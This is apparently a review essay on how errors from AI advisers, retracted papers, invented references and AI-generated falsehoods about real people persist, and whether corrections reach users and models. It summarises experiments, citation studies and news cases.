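Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested a weaker remedy. They warned people at the start that the AI could be wrong, without saying where. People did the same task, with the AI's help for 60 samples and then alone for 25.

In the first of three experiments, some students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and some read nothing about accuracy. The second and third experiments used a general warning that AI systems can make mistakes and be biased. The third also had a group who read the warning but got no help from the AI. The table again shows errors on the samples that the AI got wrong. For the second experiment, it averages two subgroups that the paper reports separately.

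| Experiment | What participants had | With the AI | Afterwards, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 people) | No information on accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2 (198 people) | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3 (243 people) | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | General warning, never any AI | 4% | 6% |

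Warned people made fewer errors in every comparison, but not all of the differences were statistically reliable. In the first experiment, the groups differed reliably only in the later part of the assisted phase, where the "20% wrong" group did better than the group told nothing. Once the AI was off, the differences could have been due to chance. In the second experiment, the warning had a clear effect over the whole session (p = 0.005), mostly because warned people copied fewer errors and so had fewer to repeat.

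The third experiment used the same task and warning as the second but had different results. While the AI was on, warned and unwarned people made its errors about equally often, and far more often than people who never had it. After it was turned off, errors fell further among warned people. They kept about 32% of their excess errors over the group that never had the AI, while unwarned people kept about 58%.

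If that pattern held up, it would matter more for correction, because it would mean that a warning helps people let go of an error they had accepted. The statistics don't yet support it. Vicente and Matute emphasise that, after the AI was turned off, the unwarned group differed significantly from the group that never had it, while the warned group did not. But the warned group did not differ significantly from the unwarned group either. Its 15% is exactly halfway between the other two groups' figures, so the data are about equally consistent with the warning having removed nearly all of the carry-over, half of it, or very little.

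The warnings also had no detectable effect on the evenly split samples in the first two experiments. In the third, people who had used the AI still sorted those samples in its direction more than people who hadn't. Knowing the AI's error rate apparently did not protect people. In the first experiment, the group told nothing about accuracy gave the best estimate of the error rate afterwards (22%, against a true 17%) but made the most errors. The "20% wrong" message may instead have worked by making people check the pictures.

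Easy checking is probably also why these warnings did better than most. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review studies of people using AI for practical tasks and find that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the remedies covered. A notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail looked more promising, and helped people catch errors in three kinds of task. Blanchard and colleagues also distinguish between being sceptical of an answer, verifying it and relying on it, and note that most studies measure only reliance. In the tissue task, a sceptical person could verify a label in a second or two, whereas verifying a chatbot's account of a lawsuit requires finding a court record.

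### Advisers whose errors come to light

A warning leaves people to find the errors themselves. Jones and colleagues instead showed some participants the right answer after each conversation and gave the others no feedback. The feedback is a specific, immediate and authoritative correction, and it also shows participants how reliable the adviser has been.

Their third experiment is the most useful because it randomly assigned 420 students to see the answers or not. Each student first answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, then got advice on five of them from GPT-4.5. On the first four, GPT-4.5 argued for the right answer every time or for the wrong answer every time. On the fifth, it always argued against the student's correct answer, which students were 95% sure of on average. Half the students talked with GPT-4.5, and the rest saw only a one-line hint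 naming an answer. The table shows how many gave up their correct answer on the fifth question.

| Adviser's record on the first four questions | Conversation, answers shown | Conversation, answers not shown | Hint, answers shown | Hint, answers not shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% | 25% | 19% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% | 6% | 16% |

When students were shown the correct answers, the always-wrong adviser persuaded 21% of them, not reliably more than the 3% or so who might have switched by chance. When they weren't shown the answers, its four wrong answers in a row did not make it less persuasive. It persuaded 48% of students, compared with 38% for the always-right adviser, though that difference could easily be noise.

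The students had rejected some of the bad advice. In the earlier conversations without answers, they accepted true arguments 81% of the time and false ones 48%. They seem to have resisted particular claims without drawing a conclusion about the adviser, much as people in the tissue experiments noticed mistakes while the group as a whole kept copying them.

When the adviser had been right on earlier questions, visible answers raised the share of students who abandoned a correct answer they had been almost certain of on the fifth question from 38% to 67%. Checking an AI and finding it accurate is a sensible way to build trust, but it leaves people more exposed to its occasional errors. The same problem arises when a chatbot keeps people's trust by correcting itself well.

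How much people trust a discredited adviser also depends on what they know. In the first experiment, where 61% of students still followed the always-wrong adviser on the fifth question, that question was the one they had been least sure about. They rated the adviser 2.5 out of 7 for reliability but followed it anyway, presumably because their own guess seemed no better. When the researchers repeated the experiment without showing the answers, 89% followed the adviser. Even students who had seen four errors thought it about equally likely that the adviser had made mistakes and that someone had instructed it to mislead them, although only the second was true.

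The researchers never retested students on the first four questions to see whether those who had accepted a wrong answer, and then seen the right one, still leaned towards the wrong one a week later. This would have tested for continued influence and needed only one more short session.

### AI advisers and human advisers

The fourth experiment compared an AI adviser, this time GPT-5, with participants recruited to play the same role. Everyone saw the right answer after each conversation. The AI was more persuasive than the human advisers over all five questions (83% against 65%). It was already more persuasive at the first disagreement (83% against 50%), before either adviser had a track record.

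These figures fill in only the "uncorrected" column of the table in the opening section. The experiment does not show whether a correction would reduce belief in an AI's false claim by the same proportion as belief in a person's.

If anything, the results on trust are evidence against persistence. On the fifth question, an AI that had been right every time persuaded 90% of people, and one that had been right half the time persuaded 55%. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Seeing errors reduced the AI's influence much more than a person's, so giving people reasons to distrust the source might work better on an AI than on a human, at least when the reason is a run of visible mistakes. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may expect machines to behave consistently and therefore give more weight to their record. They also suggest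 that human advisers got little credit for being right because they often could not explain even a correct answer well.

The comparison also doesn't isolate what people think of AI, because the 18-point gap combines the effects of the source, the arguments and the amount of text. The researchers called both kinds of adviser "an advisor", and 94% of the people talking to GPT-5 guessed that their adviser was an AI, as did 53% of those talking to a human. The AI's messages were about four times as long and much more likely to use mathematics. The human advisers were not experts and had to argue for whatever answer the researchers assigned them. Spearing and colleagues found no reliable difference when only the byline on a finished article changed, which suggests that much of the AI's advantage here came from how it argued.

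### Answers in place of "I don't know"

An error can also be harder to correct because the person never notices that she was unsure. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) describes five experiments with 3,132 people, who answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Anyone could decline to answer. Some participants could also consult a language model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers had chosen questions they expected the model to get wrong, and it was wrong almost every time.

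In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. Participants in the second experiment also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. When no money was at stake, average confidence was 30 without the AI and 76 with it, while the proportion of correct answers was 28% without it and 10% with it. Since people who could consult the AI got fewer answers right, some of them must have replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, rather than only answering questions they would otherwise have declined.

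Paying people for accuracy helped a little. The researchers offered ten cents for each correct answer, deducted ten cents for each wrong one, and neither paid nor charged for declining. In the third experiment, which repeated these terms with every question, the payments raised the share of questions people declined from 2% to 8% with access to the AI and from 32% to 41% without it. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, the AI reduced declining by about as much with money at stake as without it. Under these terms it makes sense to answer whenever one is more than half sure. In the second experiment, people with the AI and money at stake reported an average confidence of 74, so answering was reasonable given their mistaken belief in the AI.

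In the last experiment, the advice appeared without people asking for it, as AI summaries do above search results. People declined to answer 1% of questions when they saw the advice, compared with 35% without it.

These results support one step in Kidd and Birhane's argument, that a chatbot's answer settles a question for someone who was uncertain. The next step, that the person then gives less weight to later evidence, is still untested, because the researchers never told participants the right answers and asked again. They also had no group that got the same wrong answers from a person or a reference book, so any confident answer may have the same effect. The error rate is also a poor guide to current systems in general. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on the same questions, all three failed on the hardest one but were often right about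 the others. The design could not test whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the advice is usually correct.

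## Retracted papers and invented references in the published record

Nobody told the participants in the tissue experiments which of the AI's verdicts were wrong. In science, editors can formally retract a paper they conclude is unreliable, and the reference lists of later papers show how many authors kept citing it. These records cover decades and millions of papers, whereas most laboratory experiments on corrections end within an hour. Researchers have mainly used them to track papers written by people, and have only recently begun searching them for errors that AI systems introduced.

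### How a retraction reaches readers

A retraction usually begins when authors report a serious error in their own work or an outsider complains to the journal. If the editors decide that readers can't rely on the paper, they publish a notice withdrawing it and normally leave the paper online, labeled as retracted. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, recommends that editors give the reason, distinguish misconduct from honest error, and link the notice to the paper, as Sharma and Khurana (2025) explain in *Retracted Citations and Self-citations in Retracted Publications*.

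People who never see the retraction notice depend on labels elsewhere. PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, marks retracted ones. Crossref, which registers papers' permanent identifiers, distributes a database of retractions kept by the news site Retraction Watch. Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, uses this database to flag retracted trials, according to Retraction Watch's *Just over 400 U.S. patents contain citations to retracted scientific papers*.

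Readers of a retracted paper don't always see that it was retracted. *Continued use of retracted papers* (Hsiao and Schneider, 2022) cites a check of how publishers and databases displayed about 150 retracted papers. Publishers had labelled 88% of the PDFs and linked 74% of the papers to their retraction notices. PubMed had labelled every paper, while CINAHL, a nursing database, had labelled none. Copies saved before the retraction also have no label.

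Whether a flawed paper gets a retraction notice also depends on its publisher. Oppenlaender (2026), in *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, found that retraction rates ranged from 4 per 10,000 publications at Elsevier to 320 at Hindawi. Papers probably don't differ in quality by a factor of 80, so part of the gap presumably reflects how hard publishers look for problems and how readily they act. Retractions can also come late. Journals retracted just over half of the papers in Hsiao and Schneider's sample within two years of publication, but in 2020 one journal retracted a paper from 1975.

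### How far citations fall

Most papers are cited less as they age, so measuring the effect of a retraction requires a comparison. Furman, Jensen and Murray (2012), in *Governing Knowledge in the Scientific Community*, compared 677 retracted biomedical papers with the papers that appeared just before and after each one. Citations to the retracted papers fell by 50% in the first year and by 72% by the tenth, according to The Scholarly Kitchen (2012), a blog about academic publishing.

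A much larger comparison gives similar results. Mohasel Arjomandi (2026), in *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?*, matched 11,788 papers retracted between 2000 and 2021 with others from the same journal and year. In each of the five years before retraction, the retracted papers received about 1.3 times as many citations as their matches. They received 0.66 times as many in the first year after retraction and 0.47 times as many in the second. Compared with their earlier lead, those are falls of about 49% and 64%. The lead had been steady, so the papers do not seem to have been losing readers before they were retracted. Xu, Lin and Fan (2026), in *The evaluation of retraction effect by measuring changes in citation trends*, put the first-year fall at about 45%, according to a summary on the research site Synapse.

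These estimates can be converted to the share remaining, the measure used for laboratory experiments, by setting the baseline at zero citations, as if the paper had never existed. About half of a retracted paper's expected citations remain in the first year and roughly a third in the second. This share measures use rather than belief, and part of the first-year figure reflects publication delays. In one study that Hsiao and Schneider cite, medical journals took a median of 224 days to publish a paper after submission, so some authors who cited a retracted study the following year had finished writing before the retraction.

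An earlier study by Neale and colleagues found no reliable fall in citations after retraction. Furman, replying to a reader of The Scholarly Kitchen, suggested that this was because the study compared only how many citations retracted and ordinary papers received after the retraction. Papers that journals later retract tend to be cited unusually often beforehand, so they can lose a large part of their citations and still receive about as many as an ordinary paper.

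One recent study's results differ for another reason, which is that journals issued the notices late. Four researchers followed 172 papers on clinical trials by Zatollah Asemi, an Iranian nutrition researcher whose work they had reported to journals in 2019. Journals had retracted 23 and attached other warnings to 79. Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don't change citation rates, new study finds* reports that citations peaked between 45 and 65 months after publication, then declined in much the same way whether or not a paper had a notice. The notices came an average of five years after publication, when citations were at their peak or already falling. With only 23 retractions, the study could also have missed a moderate effect. Its results are therefore stronger evidence that late notices have little effect than that retractions have none.

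The number of papers that cite retracted work has grown, even though each retracted paper loses citations. Cabanac and Weber-Boer, in *Postretraction References in Biomedical and Clinical Sciences*, counted 674 papers that cited already retracted work in 2005 and 13,927 in 2024. They report a rise from 0.18% to 1.69% of all papers in the field, although their counts imply about 1.4% for 2024. The likely reason for the growth is that there is far more retracted work to cite. Retraction Watch's database listed 62,735 retracted papers in October 2026, and 13,210 of them received their first retraction notice in 2023.

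### What a citation reveals about belief

Hsiao and Schneider studied how often authors acknowledge a retraction when they cite a retracted paper. They started with 7,813 retracted papers in PubMed and found 13,252 passages that cited them in open-access articles published after the year of the retraction. They searched these passages and the five sentences on either side for words such as "retracted" and "withdrawn", checked whether the article cited the retraction notice, and read every match. Only 722 passages, or 5.4%, acknowledged the retraction. This count would miss authors who marked the paper as retracted only in the reference list, so the true share may be somewhat higher.

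Retraction also barely changed where in an article authors cited the papers. About 19% of the citing passages written before the retraction were in methods or results sections, compared with 14% of those written after it. Most of the rest were in introductions and discussions. Hsiao and Schneider conclude that authors kept citing the papers in the same way. The small drop could mean that some authors who would have built on the work stopped using it, so a larger share of the remaining citations only mentioned it in passing.

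A passing citation is weak evidence that anyone believes the paper. In a 2011 study of citations to retracted papers, Budd and colleagues classified 78% as background mentions and 16% as substantive use of the paper. Researchers often copy background references from other papers' lists and may never open the paper they cite. Others may have read it years ago and remember only the title.

Most citations that leave out the retraction probably come from authors who don't know about it. Sharma and Khurana cite a study of anaesthesia and intensive care in which 89% of authors who had cited retracted papers were unaware of the retraction. The correction never reached these authors, as with Wolf River Electric's customers, so their citations are not examples of continued influence. The remaining 11% might include some examples, but some of those authors might have had good reasons to cite the paper.

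Authors acknowledge well-known retractions more often, as one would expect if most omissions happen because authors don't know about the retraction. *The Lancet* fully retracted Andrew Wakefield's paper linking the MMR vaccine to autism in 2010, and 72% of citations between 2011 and 2018 mentioned the retraction. For two retracted papers on Covid-19, the average was 48%. However, authors often cite notorious papers to discuss the scandal, so these figures don't show that authors citing a paper for other reasons would mention its retraction if they knew about it.

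Claims from a retracted paper can also spread through papers that do not cite it. Schneider and colleagues followed a clinical trial report that its journal had retracted for falsified data. They identified 35 later papers that described its methods or results, and 161 citations to those papers. In 23 of the 161, authors relied on information from the retracted report without citing it. Checking their reference lists for retracted papers would not have revealed the problem, so citation counts miss this kind of influence.

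Citation counts can also exaggerate the influence of false claims, because a retracted paper is not always false. Of the 26,528 retractions that Sharma and Khurana analysed, about 43% were for plagiarism, duplication or fake peer review, in which someone rigs the assessment of a paper. A plagiarised result may be sound, in which case an author who cites it credits the wrong person but does not repeat a false claim. Hsiao and Schneider did not separate retractions by reason, so the 94.6% of citations that did not acknowledge the retraction include some that misled nobody.

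Other citations come from paper mills, businesses that sell fake research papers and often have those papers cite one another. Mohasel Arjomandi followed 10.5 million biomedical papers and found that those citing a retracted paper were about three times as likely to be retracted later as others in the same journal and year. But fewer than 1% of the papers citing a retracted paper had been retracted by October 2026, so paper mills probably account for a small part of the problem, unless most of their papers remain undetected.

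### Retracted papers on Wikipedia

Anyone can edit a Wikipedia article that cites a retracted study, whereas journals can't rewrite the papers that cited it. Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, examined 1,181 cases of an English Wikipedia article citing a retracted paper. In 28% of them, editors had mentioned the retraction from the start. Of the other 845 citations, editors added 608 before the retraction and 237 after it.

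By October 2024, editors had removed 464 of the 845 citations and added a warning to 103, leaving 278 uncorrected. The median time to correction was 3.68 years, counted from when the paper was both retracted and cited on the page. This estimate excludes citations that editors fixed before the retraction and accounts for those still uncorrected, the oldest of which had been there for more than 16 years.

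Shi and colleagues counted only visible changes to the article's text, not the notes that RetractionBot, an automated program, adds to reference lists, because few readers look there. Someone who checked the references might have found a warning much sooner than the median time. The bot's notes also seem to prompt human editors, since corrections came faster after the bot had flagged a citation.

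Citations to retracted papers stayed uncorrected on Wikipedia for a median of 228 days in the physical sciences, about five years in the health sciences and more than seven years in the life sciences. Editors also took longer to correct citations to highly cited papers. In journals, by contrast, highly cited papers lose more of their citations after retraction, according to a study by Memon and colleagues that Mohasel Arjomandi cites. Researchers may hear when a major paper in their field is retracted, while Wikipedia's volunteers mainly see that the paper is well known.

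Wikipedia pages that cited retracted papers without a warning had received more than 250 million views by October 2024. Most of those readers probably never reached the relevant sentence, and nobody asked them what they believed. In Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds*, the researcher Laura Kurek notes that retracted papers make up less than 0.1% of the scientific papers Wikipedia cites. Shi replies that this mostly reflects how rare retractions are. Both are right, but how long an error stays on a page matters more to a reader looking up a treatment than how small a share of the encyclopedia it represents.

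### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

Some errors spread through the literature as phrases, with no title or date that a database could flag. One example is "vegetative electron microscope", an instrument that does not exist. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, trace the term to two papers from the 1950s in *Bacteriological Reviews*. The pages had two columns, and the software that digitised them joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the other.

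The phrase next appeared in the English captions and abstracts of two Iranian papers, in 2017 and 2019. Snoswell and colleagues attribute this to a separate accident, because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

Use of the phrase increased in the 2020s, and the researchers suspected that language models were the cause. To test this, they gave several models snippets of the original papers to complete. The early models GPT-2 and BERT did not produce the phrase, but GPT-3 did so consistently, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 also reproduced it. This is good evidence that the later models had absorbed the error, most likely from Common Crawl, a vast archive of web pages that developers use as training data. But text from the original papers is a strong cue, so the test doesn't show how often a model would offer the phrase to a researcher who asked for help with an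 ordinary methods section.

According to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*, the exposure began in November 2022, when a Russian chemist using a pseudonym noticed the phrase in a paper about removing ibuprofen from wastewater and commented on PubPeer, a site where people discuss published papers. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who investigates research fraud, then found several more papers, most with authors from Iran. Another investigator matched the ibuprofen paper to a Telegram advert offering authorship.

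Magazinov suggested that an AI model picked up the phrase from the badly scanned page and that a network of fraudsters then copied the model's text from paper to paper. The ibuprofen paper appeared before ChatGPT's release, although GPT-3 already existed. A translation error followed by ordinary copying would explain the phrase at least as well. AI models may have kept the phrase in circulation, but the evidence doesn't show that a model introduced it into any particular paper.

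The phrase still appeared in print after it was exposed. In February 2024, 15 months after the chemist's comment, an Elsevier journal published a paper that described using the technique on cellulose made by bacteria. A year later the journal's editor-in-chief was still defending the phrase as a shorter way of saying "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". Elsevier eventually issued a correction. Another publisher, MDPI, had already corrected one of its papers to say "scanning electron microscopy", and Springer Nature had retracted the ibuprofen paper in 2024. The retraction notice listed several reasons, including compromised peer review and "nonstandard phrases", but did not specify which phrase was wrong or why.

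In April 2025, a Google Scholar search found 22 papers containing the phrase, about as many as in February. The Problematic Paper Screener, a program that searches about 130 million articles a week for signs of fraud, now flags the phrase. Removing it from AI training data would be harder because, as Snoswell and colleagues point out, a simple filter would also remove the articles that explain the mistake.

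People could repeat the phrase without believing that vegetative electron microscopes exist. Authors may have pasted it in without noticing, and reviewers may have missed it. The psychological accounts of why corrected claims keep their influence all concern what people remember or believe, so they explain little about an error that people copy without thinking.

### References to papers that never existed

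When asked for sources, language models can also invent whole references, attaching a plausible title to real researchers and a real journal. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises a 2023 test on 42 topics in which 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were entirely fabricated. The fabricated references always named real journals, which makes them hard to spot by eye. Those models are long out of date, but the number of invented references in print has kept rising.

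*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) describes a study in *The Lancet* by Topaz and colleagues, who searched 125.6 million references and found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 biomedical papers. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found nearly 300 papers with such references at three major language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. The table shows how common these papers were. Its conference rates come from percentages in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations*.

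| Papers with at least one invented reference | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical papers | 1 in 2,828 | not given | 1 in 458 | 1 in 277 |
| Three language-technology conferences | not given | 1 in 357 | 1 in 39 | not given |

In biomedicine, papers with invented references are still less common than papers that cite retracted work, which made up about 1 in 71 papers in 2024 by Cabanac and Weber-Boer's counts. But papers with invented references became about ten times as common in roughly three years. The conference figures are more surprising, since the researchers there study language models and should know that these models invent references.

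Zhao and colleagues examined 111 million references in four collections of papers and estimated that about 147,000 invented ones appeared in 2025 alone, more than 36 times as many as Topaz and colleagues found over three years. The two studies used different collections, and an estimate can include references that a careful count would leave out, so the trend is much better established than the total number of invented references.

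*Testing Our Foundations* (2026) started with 464 suspicious references in papers on computing education, but classified only 30, in 14 papers, as invented after checking them by hand. Most of the others may have been ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong year or a misspelt title, which people made long before chatbots. At the field's main American conference, the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, the number of invented references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

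Automated tools can also miss invented references. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) re-examined 50 survey papers about AI and found 13 fabricated references in four of them. The first version of the audit had failed to extract any references from three of those four papers. Seven of the fabrications were in a single paper, including one credited to an author named "The AI Guy". Because the fabrications cluster in a few papers, an average rate is a poor guide to the typical author, who may have none.

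These counts show how many invented references reached print but not how they got there. One author may have received a reference from a chatbot, and another may have copied it from the first author's list, as researchers often do with real references. If so, the error could continue without the AI, like the habits that participants in the tissue experiments kept after losing the assistant. Distinguishing copied references from those supplied by a chatbot would require tracing individual invented references from their first appearance through later papers, as Snoswell and colleagues did with the microscopy phrase.

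No journal can retract an invented reference, so editors can act only on the paper that cites it. They can publish a correction that removes or replaces the reference, or retract the whole paper if the problem undermines its findings. Publishers set very different thresholds for retraction. The 17 invented references from the 2026 symposium are in the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which describes its threshold as "extremely high". Oppenlaender reports that 98.3% of ACM's 354 retractions relate to a single incident. A quiet correction therefore seems more likely there than a retraction.

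Replacing an invented reference may not correct the claim it supported. Learning that a source doesn't exist removes support for the claim without showing that it is false. An author who finds a real paper that says the same thing can leave the sentence unchanged. If no such paper exists, a careful editor would ask for the claim to be removed too, but a correction that deals only with the reference list leaves readers to work out that the claim is unsupported.

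The same problem occurs outside journals. In 2026, *The New York Times* found several made-up or misattributed quotations in *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI reshapes reality, and a reporter who covered AI lost his job after publishing quotations that an AI had invented, according to Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*. In both cases, a publisher could correct the text and a real person could deny having said the words, whereas nobody is misquoted, and so nobody objects, when a reference cites a nonexistent paper by a nonexistent author.

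Cabanac and Weber-Boer recommend that publishers check reference lists for retracted papers before publication. The same check could catch invented references if someone confirms the suspicious ones by hand. It would matter more for invented references, because databases have no later notice about them to pass on. A researcher who copied one into her own paper would not hear about a correction to the paper she copied it from unless she went back to look.

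## Whether corrections reach AI users and AI models

A retraction notice stays with the paper, so later readers may see it. A chatbot gives its answer to one person, who is not normally told when the company improves the system, though the next person to ask may get a better answer. Models can also keep repeating a claim long after it is formally withdrawn, because the withdrawal left little trace in their training.

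### Fixing the next answer

When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a man from Trondheim with no public profile, asked ChatGPT who he was, it generated a false story that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The story had his home town and the number of his sons right. noyb (2025), an Austrian privacy group, described the episode in a complaint to Norway's data protection authority. Holmen had already complained to ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, and received a template reply.

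OpenAI updated ChatGPT to search the web when someone asks who a person is, and according to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), it stopped calling Holmen a murderer. But his original conversation still exists, and noyb says the false story may also remain in the model, because OpenAI uses conversations as training data by default. In an earlier case about a public figure's date of birth, OpenAI told noyb that it could not correct the data and could only block it from appearing in response to certain prompts.

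The model may have no stored sentence about Holmen to correct. Jansen explains in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that a model that invents a fact about someone is producing new text, not repeating an error in its training data. If so, the fault lies in the model's tendency to supply a biography for any name, and a web search is a reasonable way to stop it. But the search does not correct what any neighbour was told about Holmen before the update, and nobody knows whether any neighbour asked.

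In one heading of its complaint, noyb asks the authority to make OpenAI notify "all the recipients of the output". In the paragraph under that heading, noyb requests only a temporary restriction on how OpenAI processes Holmen's data, so the complaint includes no explanation of how OpenAI would notify recipients. In late November 2026, 20 months after the filing, noyb still listed the case as pending, now with Ireland's regulator in charge.

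In December 2025 the Sipekne'katik First Nation cancelled a concert by the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac because Google's AI Overview, the summary above the search results, falsely said he had convictions for sexual offences. The Canadian Press' *AI-generated content wrongly accuses fiddler Ashley MacIsaac of being sex offender* (2025) reports that the material came from articles about another man with the same surname. Google amended the results, according to The Fader's *Musician says Google AI falsely accused him of sexual assault* (2026), and the First Nation apologised publicly.

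Here the correction reached the people who had been misled only because they confronted MacIsaac, which let him tell them they were wrong. A concert organiser who read the same summary and quietly booked someone else would not have had that conversation. MacIsaac wondered whether he had lost earlier concerts that way. Google's Canadian arm said it uses such mistakes to improve its system, which again helps people who search later.

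In December MacIsaac said Google had apologised, but in the lawsuit he filed in February he said it had neither apologised nor made a full retraction, according to CKOM, a Canadian radio station. He dropped the suit on 29 July without giving a reason (Ridder, 2026, *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*), so no court has ruled on which account is right.

A court can order a company to stop repeating a false AI-generated claim, but such a ban does not tell people who have already read the claim that it was false. In May 2026, a regional court in Munich granted an injunction barring Google from spreading claims in its AI Overviews that a publishing house ran subscription scams. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) describes the accusations as false. Google had left the text uncorrected even after a cease-and-desist letter, according to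 Tech Newsday's *German court rules Google liable for false statements in AI Overviews* (2026).

### How often people check

Users who receive no correction notice learn of an error only if they look for it. Google argued in a Munich court case that people can verify what an AI Overview says. *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that the court rejected this argument and that Google repeated it afterwards. Surveys suggest that some people check, but far from all.

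The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, surveys news habits every year. In 2026, 10% of respondents had used a chatbot for news in the past week, according to its *How people are using AI chatbots for news* (2026). Of the people who use chatbots for news, 42% said they always or often click through to the original sources, according to Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026*. The share was highest in South Korea, at 56%, and was 26% in Denmark.

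The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* gives a much smaller figure from the same survey, under a heading about almost nobody clicking through. It reports that 4% of all respondents always or often go from a chatbot to the sources, compared with 19% for search engines. The figures are compatible because 42% of a tenth of the population is about 4%. The 4% figure mostly reflects how few people get news from chatbots, so the 42% figure is the better guide to what a chatbot user does.

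Among chatbot users who click through to links, 44% do so to verify facts. If that also holds for those who click often, about 18% of people who use chatbots for news regularly follow a link to check something. National Law Review's *Nearly 80% of Americans Make Decisions Based on AI*, a press release and so a weaker source, gives a similar number from an American survey outside the news context. In that survey, 17.4% of AI users, and 14% of daily users, say they always verify what an AI tells them, while 46% of all users say they check the sources an AI cites. People tend to overstate habits they think they ought to have, so the true rates are probably lower.

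Distrust of AI doesn't seem to make up for corrections that don't reach users. Only a fifth of the Reuters Institute's respondents said they trusted chatbots' answers, while 37% trusted the news in general. But in Spearing and colleagues' study, inoculated readers trusted AI less and still relied on the article it had generated.

People's own checks can fail too. In the American survey, 72% of users who want to verify an AI's answer turn to Google, where another AI summary may appear first. A concert organiser who followed the links in the overview about MacIsaac would have found real articles about an offender called MacIsaac, and would have had to read them closely to notice that he was a different person.

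Low rates of checking matter more than they might seem, because a correction can only remove influence from people who receive it. Across everyone who read a false claim, the share of its influence that remains is roughly

share remaining overall = 1 − (proportion reached × share removed among those reached)

If a fifth of readers check a claim, and what they find removes two thirds of its effect on them, 87% of the total effect remains. A perfect correction that reached the same fifth would leave 80%, while one that removed only half of the effect but reached everybody would leave 50%. Better wording, the subject of most laboratory research on corrections, therefore helps little until more people see the correction. This calculation also overstates the benefit of checking, because it assumes that people who check had believed the claim as firmly as everyone else, when they are probably the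 ones who already had doubts.

Companies could reach more people by sending a notice to everyone whose saved conversations contain the error. They already keep many of those conversations, including Holmen's. Finding the affected conversations would be hard because a model words the same falsehood differently each time, and some users would object to a company searching their chats. A notice that named Holmen would also remind people of a false murder story they might have forgotten.

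### Offline models and retracted papers

A model may also miss a correction that appears in journals and databases. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers and asked whether each had been retracted. The models were GPT OSS 120B (OpenAI), Gemma 3 27B (Google) and DeepSeek R1 70B, which anyone can download and run offline. None is among the newest models at the end of 2026.

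Thelwall chose the papers to make the test easy. They had drawn unusual attention on social media, and journals had retracted all of them before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training data ended. Even so, GPT OSS wrongly labelled 82% of them as not retracted, Gemma 84% and DeepSeek 88%. All three models were wrong about the same 125 of the 161 papers.

The models had evidently learned something about retractions. All three correctly flagged the same 14 papers, whereas by chance they would have agreed on fewer than one. They also very rarely called a sound paper retracted. Thelwall asked the same question about some 34,000 ordinary articles from the publisher MDPI. When the models saw only titles and abstracts, 28 of about 49,000 usable answers were false claims of retraction.

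But when the model correctly said that a paper had been retracted, it often invented the justification. The reason it gave was usually partly or completely wrong, and the volume number was almost always wrong. In one of the false alarms, the model wrote a full retraction notice that accused the paper's authors of copying text and figures without acknowledgement. There had been no retraction and no copying, so the attempt to supply a missing correction had produced a new and libellous error.

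The prompt may have made the models do worse at identifying retractions than they could have. It told them to answer "from its title and abstract", and many of their explanations for a "no" were that the text contained no sign of a retraction. A model following the instruction literally would give that answer whatever its training data contained. On the other hand, a direct question about a correction is an easier test for models, as it is for people. Chatbot users seldom ask whether a paper has been retracted. They ask about its subject, and Thelwall cites an earlier study suggesting that offline models may never take retraction into account when answering such questions.

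Web search should help a good deal, because a model that can look up a paper doesn't depend on what it retained from training. Thelwall restricts his conclusions to offline models for this reason, but he did not test models with search. His results suggest that models can use a retraction label when it appears in the text they are given. Three of the MDPI articles turned out to be retracted, with "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles, and when the models received the full texts, they recognised the retraction in eight of nine answers.

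A search helps only if it finds a labeled copy, and some databases and saved PDFs carry no label. The model also has to run the search, and searching introduces errors of its own. Search ended the false murder story about Holmen, whose name evidently led to nothing damning online, but the errors in the summary about MacIsaac came from its use of online articles.

### Errors that users bring back

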